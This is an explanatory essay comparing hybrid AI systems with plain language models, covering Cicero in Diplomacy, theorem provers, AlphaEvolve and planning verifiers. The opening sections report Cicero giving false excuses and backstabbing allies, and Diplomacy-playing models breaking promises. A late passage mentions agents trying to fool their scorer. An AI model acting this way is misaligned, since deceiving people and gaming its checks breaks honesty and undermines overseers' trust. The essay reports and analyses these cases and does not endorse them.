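Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, gives a better account of how it misled people. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes him at length. When Cicero planned to attack someone, he says, the dialogue model drafted honest messages about the plan. The filter for unwise messages then rejected all of them, so Cicero sent nothing. If the two players were still allies afterwards, Cicero would often open the next round with something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". The other player often forgave it, at least the first time.

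The silence came from the planner and the filter, which together stopped Cicero from revealing a hostile plan. The excuse presumably came from imitation, because people often say this after being silent. It was false, but no part of the program checked whether Cicero had really missed a message. Dharna and colleagues describe the silence and the excuse as a strategy that Cicero learned, but the dialogue model was never trained with reinforcement learning. Nobody designed the combination either. It emerged from separate parts, each performing its own function.

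Zijlstra's account also contradicts a stronger claim by one of the designers, quoted by Park and colleagues, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. Cicero sometimes did so after it stopped sending messages. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classes Cicero as a deceptive system despite its designers' efforts, because it judges a system by what it leads others to accept.

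The measured rates of broken commitments don't contradict this. They suggest that Cicero broke its word less often per message than people did, but only about half of the cases the detector flagged were real. The detector also missed promises of a general alliance, because it checked only for commitments to particular moves. Cicero sent far more messages than people did, so the difference is smaller when counted by player: about 1.3 detected broken commitments per game for each Cicero and 1.4 for each person. The measure also leaves out attacks by players who had said nothing beforehand.

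People labelled 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 45 of their messages to other people. These lies made up about 5.3% of the messages Cicero received and 2.0% of the messages people received. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero more because they didn't expect it to hold a grudge. That expectation was reasonable, because Cicero's planner doesn't calculate how a lie will affect the relationship in later years of the game.

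"Largely honest" fairly describes what Cicero said about its current plans, but not how it acted as an ally. To guarantee that Cicero kept its promises, the designers would have needed to put them in a form the program could enforce. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* took this approach with simpler Diplomacy agents, which negotiated binding contracts through a fixed protocol. Such agents can't break an agreement, but they can discuss only what the protocol covers.

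### Structure, search or scale

Marcus and Davis emphasise Cicero's hand-built structure. They also point out that experts annotated thousands of messages and that the team built data sets to fix particular weaknesses, such as miscounting units or misunderstanding negation. They conclude that machine learning may be more valuable inside highly structured systems than on its own.

They also note that this structure makes Cicero hard to adapt. It would need people to play another 125,000 games on a new map before it could learn that map, while AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, could learn to play on a larger Go board just by playing itself again. They add that Cicero doesn't represent the thoughts that a human negotiator presumably has, such as "France thinks I am moving to Holland".

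Other people give more credit to search and scale. Cicero's dialogue model would have been among the largest language models a few years earlier, and its self-play used up to 448 graphics processors. The ablations partly support this view, since Cicero's scores depended on self-play but not on its intents and filters.

The planner is harder to assign to one side. Marcus and Davis can count it as structure, because people wrote the algorithm. Sutton could count it as search, one of two general methods he recommends. Cicero's success therefore fits both views, and a winning hybrid can't by itself show that a simpler system wouldn't soon catch up. A commenter on *Meta AI announces Cicero*, a 2022 discussion on the forum LessWrong, predicted that within a year or two somebody would get a more general model to do the same without "all these dongles".

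### Diplomacy with fewer special parts

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, fine-tuned a language model to choose moves in Diplomacy without messages. A player with ten units, each with about 26 possible orders, has roughly 140 trillion combinations to choose from. DipLLM picks an order for one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already chosen:

π(a₁, …, a_D | s) = π(a₁ | s) × π(a₂ | s, a₁) × … × π(a_D | s, a₁, …, a_D₋₁)

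Here, s is the board, D is the number of units and a₁ to a_D are their orders. A language model writes a sentence in the same way, one token at a time. The untrained model played against six copies of an older program that imitates people. It scored 0.2% when it had to give all its orders at once and 9.9% when it gave them one by one. Fine-tuning raised these scores to 0.8% and 29.4%.

In games among several programs, DipLLM had an average score of 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%, but Cicero played with its search switched off. DipLLM also won more than an equal share of games against six Ciceros that did use search. Fine-tuning DipLLM took an estimated 1.5% of the data that Cicero needed.

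The simpler design's apparent victory depended on a planner. To make DipLLM's training data, Xu and colleagues had the older program play games, then used piKL, the planning algorithm behind Cicero, to estimate the value of its possible moves. DipLLM learned to favour the moves that piKL rated highly. Xu and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation and report early signs that adding search during play makes DipLLM stronger. So a language model can learn much of a planner's skill at the game, but the experiment doesn't show that it could have learned as much without the planner.

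Duffy and colleagues tested general-purpose models, without special training, on the full game of Diplomacy, including messages between players. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion weights. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 did best. Scores also rose with the models' ratings as general chatbots (a correlation of 0.65).

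The models also made mistakes that explicit rules could prevent. Their prompts listed every legal move, yet the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders. A program that had to choose from the list would never make this error.

However, the models were easy to redirect by rewording their instructions, although this is supposed to be an advantage of hybrids. Devstral-Small won three of ten games with the basic instructions and nine of ten after the researchers told it, in increasingly forceful language, to attack instead of holding its units still.

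Four of the models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises, according to two copies of GPT-4o used as judges. These rates aren't comparable with Cicero's 0.8%, which is a share of all messages, because most messages contain no promise. The models broke promises of support most often, between 66% and 76% of the time. Such models often get support orders wrong, so some of these broken promises were probably mistakes.

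These games show that a program can play full Diplomacy without Cicero's special parts, but not that it can play as well as Cicero, because its opponents were small models rather than Cicero or people. The commenter's prediction was therefore partly right, though a little early. The test used models from 2025, and current ones would presumably do better.

Playing well and negotiating like a person may also be different skills. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics in human games, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. For each tactic, players who used it more tended to gain more supply centres. The strongest correlation, for discussing moves, was only 0.24, and the tactic may not have caused the gains, because a player who is doing well has more units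 to discuss and more people who want to talk.

The researchers then had three language models, with 8 to 24 billion weights, write single replies at 1,000 points in human games. The models used a different mix of tactics from people, and all of them offered less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts. Fine-tuning on messages from players who were gaining ground brought the models closer to the human mix. This shows that a model can learn by imitation to write more like a successful negotiator, but nobody knows whether it would have helped the models win, since they never played a game.

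### Cicero and the five claims

**Meaning.** Within the game, Cicero has much of what Bender and Koller said a text-only system lacks, because its training data connected each message to the moves behind it. The finished program uses this connection to get from plans to messages and from messages to plans. This supports Bender and Koller's view of what a learner needs, but also shows that a machine can get it. The connection covers only moves, however, so when Cicero mentioned a girlfriend, nothing in the program corresponded to one.

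On truthfulness, the objection fits the dialogue model fairly well, because the model learned to predict what players write, including their lies and excuses. The parts that Bakhtin and colleagues added made the system more accurate about the board and the plan. Those parts did not prevent the false excuse for missing a message, and the filter meant to protect Cicero's interests could block an honest warning.

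Cicero's planner can correctly compute the effect of an intervention, in this case giving a certain set of orders, because it applies the rules of the game to those orders. But people wrote the rules, so Cicero is not evidence that a network can learn causes from text.

Cicero is much weaker at modeling the effects of messages. The network that predicts people's responses can treat a sign of agreement, such as thanks, as a cause of it. The planner corrects some of these mistakes, but it doesn't account for a message's long-term effect on trust.

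Cicero as a whole clearly played better than most people in the league. Its skill seems to come mainly from planning and self-play. The best evidence that these methods can go beyond human play comes from Diplodocus, a related program that plays without messages. Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that Diplodocus often played Germany as a naval power, which experienced players avoid because fleets do little to defend it. As England, it once abandoned its entire homeland, later recaptured it and finished in an extremely strong position. Zijlstra now fights harder for certain safe regions when under attack, an idea he took from the program. Diplodocus learned all this despite a penalty for straying too far from human habits.

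There is no comparable evidence for Cicero's dialogue model. Cicero persuaded people less often than they persuaded each other, and the content of its messages made no clear difference in games played only by copies of Cicero. Perhaps people who didn't suspect a bot would have found it more persuasive, but the league didn't measure that.

Cicero has a goal in the plain sense that its planner chooses orders mainly for their expected score. The dialogue model doesn't have this goal and only writes messages to fit the planner's intent. The planner therefore supplies the goal that Sutton says language models lack, but this doesn't show that he was wrong about the language model itself.

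Keeping the goal in a separate part has practical benefits. Wongkamjan and colleagues could read Cicero's intents from a log, but had to ask people to write theirs down. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) reused Cicero's estimates of how good a position is to flag proposals that were likely deceptive. But the intents don't cover everything Cicero says. Someone reading the log could see that Cicero planned to attack an ally, but not what excuse it would make afterwards.

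## Other hybrids and what their explicit parts contribute

Cicero had no way to check whether a message would persuade anyone or whether an excuse was true. Mathematics, programming and planning puzzles suit hybrid systems better, because a program can often check whether an answer is right. Researchers can also run cleaner experiments in these fields. To learn what an explicit part contributes, they need to remove or replace it and keep everything else the same, but surprisingly few do.

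### A network that adds points to a diagram

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program from 2024, proves theorems in plane geometry. People first translate a problem into a formal language. A hand-written deduction engine then applies rules to the given facts until it reaches the conclusion or can derive no new facts. If it gets stuck, a language model suggests an addition to the diagram, and the engine tries again with the extra facts.

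Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine fails at first, so the language model suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC. Now the triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, so their angles match too, and the engine finishes the proof. The engine also turns statements about angles and lengths into equations. For example, it derives b = d from a − b = b − c, d − c = a − d and b − c = c − e.

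Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, trained the language model without any human proofs. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, ran the engine on them and traced each conclusion back to the facts its proof needed. Some proofs used points that weren't needed to state the conclusion, and the model learned to suggest points like these. The model had only 151 million weights and learned to imitate text by predicting the next token, but a program had written that text.

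They tested several systems on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Engine with geometric rules only | 7 |
| Engine with geometric rules and algebra | 14 |
| Full engine with suggestions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine with suggestions from hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

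The algebra added seven problems and the trained network another 11. Suggestions from human rules of thumb added only four, as one would expect from Sutton's "Bitter Lesson". The network's suggestions were also good enough that the system still solved 21 problems with less than 2% of the usual search budget.

These comparisons mostly show what the network adds to the engine. Trinh and colleagues don't report how many proofs their network could write without the engine, and GPT-4's score of zero doesn't tell us, because GPT-4 is a different model with different training. The engine's proofs also helped train the network. When the researchers skipped the stage of training on all of these proofs and used only those with added points, the system solved 21 problems instead of 25.

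### AlphaProof and Lean

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, writes proofs in the language of the proof checker Lean. A Lean proof consists of steps called tactics, and after each one Lean works out what remains to be proved. For instance, a useful tactic for proving that there are infinitely many primes is to let p be the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. It then remains to show that p is bigger than n.

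*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how the system chooses tactics. A network with 3 billion weights takes in the remaining goals, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will take. A search program uses these estimates to choose which partial proofs to extend, much as AlphaGo does with moves. Lean runs every tactic and rejects the invalid ones.

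AlphaProof's network first learned to predict code and mathematical text, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, which required far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a language model translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. The network learned only from attempts that Lean accepted.

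For a very hard problem, AlphaProof can generate hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases, and train on them before it solves the original. Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on 258 past non-geometry Olympiad problems. AlphaProof solved 33% with an average of two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips, 44% with 12 hours, and 58% with 500 chip-days of this extra training.

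The results are good evidence that search and reinforcement learning helped. But every version used Lean, so the results don't show how well a similar network would do without it. The next two Olympiads provided the closest thing to such a test.

### Silver in Lean, gold in ordinary language

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. A newer version of AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold.

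Experts translated the five problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof, and each of its solutions took two to three days, while contestants get nine hours for the whole exam. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For these, Google's Gemini model guessed 500 answers, and AlphaProof tried to eliminate the wrong ones. It disproved 99% of them for one problem but only 7% for another.

A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems, a gold-medal score, writing their proofs in ordinary language. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl notes that such models often produce several solutions and then grade them to choose the best, which would help human contestants too. If the gold-medal models did this, they still had a checking step, but it was learned.

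So a system can reach this level without a formal checker. This doesn't show that Lean had been holding AlphaProof back, because the 2025 models were newer and the problems were different. Formal systems had improved too. According to Riehl, the company Harmonic produced Lean proofs for five of the six problems in 2025, and ByteDance did so for four.

Riehl favors Lean because it makes proofs easier to trust. She has found that chatbots are usually right about standard topics but subtly wrong at the edge of research. When she asked models a question from her field, category theory, they all made the same mistake. She might spend hours checking a stranger's ordinary-language proof line by line, but if the proof were in Lean, she would only have to check that the theorem as stated was the intended one.

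### Three ways to use a checker

Developers can use a checker to train a model, to guide it while it answers, or to confirm a finished result. To see how these uses differ, suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time and a program can always recognise a correct answer.

- **In training**, the developers reward answers that pass. This might raise the success rate to 60%, but the other 40% of answers are still wrong, and users get no warning.
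- **While answering**, the model can keep trying until an answer passes. If its attempts are independent, it will succeed within 20 attempts 88% of the time. It never returns a wrong answer, though it sometimes returns none.
- **To confirm a finished result**, the checker examines a single answer. The model is still right only 10% of the time, but users know when.

AlphaProof uses Lean in all three ways. It learns from proofs that Lean accepts, uses Lean at every step of its search, and runs each finished proof through Lean again as a separate file.

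People often overstate what a checker contributes. For example, Aaronson reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came with a Lean version. That version is an excellent reason to believe the proof, but it doesn't show that Lean helped the model find it.

### Programs that compete for a score

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses a language model to improve computer programs. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a scoring function (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). In each round, the system picks some earlier programs from a database and shows them to the model with their scores. The model proposes an edit, and the system runs the new program, scores it and adds the result to the database.

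One task was to multiply two four-by-four matrices, or grids of numbers, with as few multiplications as possible. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes 49 when applied twice. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that searches for such methods, and the scoring function measured how few multiplications each edited program could achieve. After 15 successive edits, the program found a method that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers.

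The language model didn't have to predict which edits would work, because the scoring function tested them. The same loop, applied to more than 50 open mathematical problems, matched the best known results on about three-quarters and produced new results on about a fifth.

AlphaEvolve also wrote a formula that Google uses to assign jobs to machines in its data centres. If a job would take a share c of a machine's free processing power and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is:

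score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The scheduler favours the machine with the highest score. A machine scores −3 if the job would take half of its processing power and half of its memory, but −5.25 if the job would take 20% of the processing power and 80% of the memory. The formula therefore tends to avoid leaving a machine with plenty of one resource and none of the other. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

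This illustrates the practical case for explicit structure. Novikov and colleagues chose the formula over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, partly because engineers can read and debug the formula. The scheduler applies it only to machines with room for the job, so a bad formula could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine that is too small.

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations of AlphaEvolve on two tasks. The system did worse when it always started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes. On the matrix task, it also did worse with only a small language model. Both the hand-written loop and the learned model therefore contribute to the results. No ablation removed the scoring function, since the method can't work without one.

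*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source program of the same type. With matched settings and budgets, the program beat two other open-source programs on six of nine problems. If the language models were the same, the difference must come from the loop, which selects earlier attempts and presents them to the model.

Writing the scoring function can be hard. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. These experts should therefore get some of the credit for AlphaEvolve's discoveries.

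A scoring function also usually tests only some of the possible inputs. When AlphaEvolve sped up part of the code that runs Google's language models, it compared each new version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every input. A talk abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences describes a similar division of labour in mathematics. AlphaEvolve has sometimes found a general formula from a limited number of cases, and researchers have combined it with proof tools such as AlphaProof.

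### Plans that a verifier sends back

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models retrieve plans they have seen rather than working out new ones. They reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be carried out and reached the goal.

Many of their tests use Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. In "Mystery Blocksworld", the researchers replaced the names of the actions and objects with misleading ones. This makes no difference to a conventional planner, but the share of puzzles GPT-4 solved fell from about a third to at most 4%.

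Their remedy, LLM-Modulo, works like the office robot that had to fetch a key. A language model drafts a plan, and critics examine it. Some critics are programs that check strict requirements, such as whether each action is possible or whether a trip stays within budget. Others, which can be language models, assess style. A controller combines the problems they find into a new prompt, and the model drafts another plan. The system returns a plan only when it passes all the strict checks.

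With up to 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4's success rate rose to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in a puzzle about delivering packages. In Mystery Blocksworld the rate was only about 10%, because GPT-4 rarely drafted a valid plan for the verifier to accept.

A related experiment by Kambhampati's group comes closer to isolating the value of an explicit checker. The group had GPT-4 colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. When GPT-4 also judged its own answers and tried again, it did worse than with a single attempt, because it rejected correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. At least for GPT-4, retrying didn't help without a reliable check for when to stop.

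*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) repeated the approach with o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. The table below includes Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid.

| Task | o1-preview alone | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, at least 20 moves | 24% | 98% |
| Colouring a network of 20 points | 64% | 94% |
| Planning a holiday | 10% | 65% |
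| Sokoban | 13% | 44% |
| Planning a route through ten cities | 4% | 16% |

Some of these gains may come from the extra attempts rather than from the error messages. If each attempt at a long Blocksworld puzzle had an independent 24% chance of success, o1-preview would solve about 85% of the puzzles within seven attempts. But some puzzles are harder than others, so retrying without error messages would probably solve fewer. The system would still need the verifier to pick out the correct plan.

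Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all the standard Blocksworld puzzles in about a tenth of a second each, which raises the question of why anyone would use a language model for them. Kambhampati and colleagues respond that such planners need a complete formal description of the problem, which most real problems lack.

### Newer models without a verifier

The claim that language models can't plan is out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models without tools on 360 new puzzles from eight families. Some had as many as 477 blocks and solutions of more than 1,000 moves. The researchers used a verifier only to check the finished plans.

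| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

With ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more puzzles than the best conventional planner. With random names it solved almost as many. Its written reasoning showed that it sometimes recognised a familiar puzzle in disguise, such as Sokoban, which might have helped. But it never recognised four of the eight families, and on those it solved only seven fewer puzzles than with ordinary names, which is hard to explain as retrieval of familiar plans.

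The conventional planners still have advantages. On the puzzles about exploring with rovers, they solved about twice as many as Gemini. They often finish in seconds on a single processor, while the language models need vast amounts of computing power. Conventional planners also produce only valid plans, and some can guarantee the shortest one.

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, ran a more direct ablation, giving the same models the same problems with and without a planner. In the hybrid version, the language model translates the problem into a formal planning language, corrects the translation using error messages and passes it to the planner, which finds the plan.

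| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 hybrid | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Logistics | 49% | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Logistics with disguised names | 7% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| Scheduling meetings in a calendar | 83% | 85% | 93% | 93% |

The planner made a very large difference to GPT-5.4 on the first four tasks and almost none to Gemini 3 Flash. An explicit part can therefore be essential with one model and redundant with another, at least on problems of this size. But GPT-5.4's low scores are odd, because the older GPT-5 did well on the much harder puzzles in Corrêa and colleagues' tests. Perhaps GPT-5.4 did less reasoning before it answered.

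The planner also made little difference when the task was to fit meetings into people's calendars. The hard part there may be understanding the request, which a planner can't help with.

The value of an explicit part is harder to measure when the output is prose. Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*, used a design much like Cicero's, in which a chess engine supplied facts such as how good a move was and a language model wrote a comment to fit. Judges preferred these comments to those of a model that saw the board but had no help from the engine, though only in 54% to 59% of cases. These preferences alone don't show whether the engine added little or the judges, who were crowdworkers, couldn't always tell good chess advice from bad.

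### Agent software in 2026

Most people who use a hybrid system today are probably using an agent. A coding agent, for example, is a language model inside a hand-written program. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running tests, and the program carries it out and sends back the result. This continues until the model stops or reaches a limit. The program may also block certain commands or ask the user for permission before running them.

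This software is clearly a hybrid, and Marcus counts its success as vindication because developers now surround language models with hand-written loops, tools and tests.

His critics can reply that a coding agent's ability comes mostly from the model. AlphaGeometry's engine carries out every deduction in its proofs, but the loop in a coding agent contains no knowledge about the task. The same loop can fix a tax calculator or a video game, and the model chooses what to try and interprets the results. Sutton's objection to building in human knowledge doesn't apply to most of this software, because it contains so little.

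Tests are the strongest part of Marcus's case because a program either passes a test or fails it, and the model gets that result from outside itself. However, the tests have to be out of the agent's reach, since an agent may try to fool even an explicit checker, as the OpenAI agents did when they spent days trying to fool their scorer.

Whether a system counts as a hybrid therefore can't settle the dispute, but experiments could help. Researchers could run one model in several loops, then several models in one loop, and see which change affects the results more. Each version would need the same amount of computing power, since a loop that allows 20 attempts has an advantage over a single answer. La Malfa and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome will depend heavily on the model.

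Repeating the comparison as models improve would be more informative. Hybrids should keep their lead on long and unfamiliar problems if Marcus is right that networks need symbolic help to reason reliably. If the lead keeps shrinking on problems of every length, the explicit parts were mostly making up for weak models. The planning results so far favour the second view, though no one has run the same series of hybrids alongside each generation of models.

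Researchers could also replace the explicit checker with the model's own judgement and keep the rest of the loop. GPT-4 failed this test when colouring networks. If current models pass, that would suggest checking is important but doesn't require a hand-written program. Users might still want one for the guarantee.

A model that answers without a checker keeps what it learned from checkers in training. Corrêa and colleagues think that GPT-5's leap in planning probably came from its training on problems that require reasoning. Developers often use programs to score such training, so Marcus could fairly claim some credit for symbolic methods. But it would be strange to say that a checker used only in training does the model's planning, just as it would be strange to say that a marked workbook does the sums of a student who learned from it.
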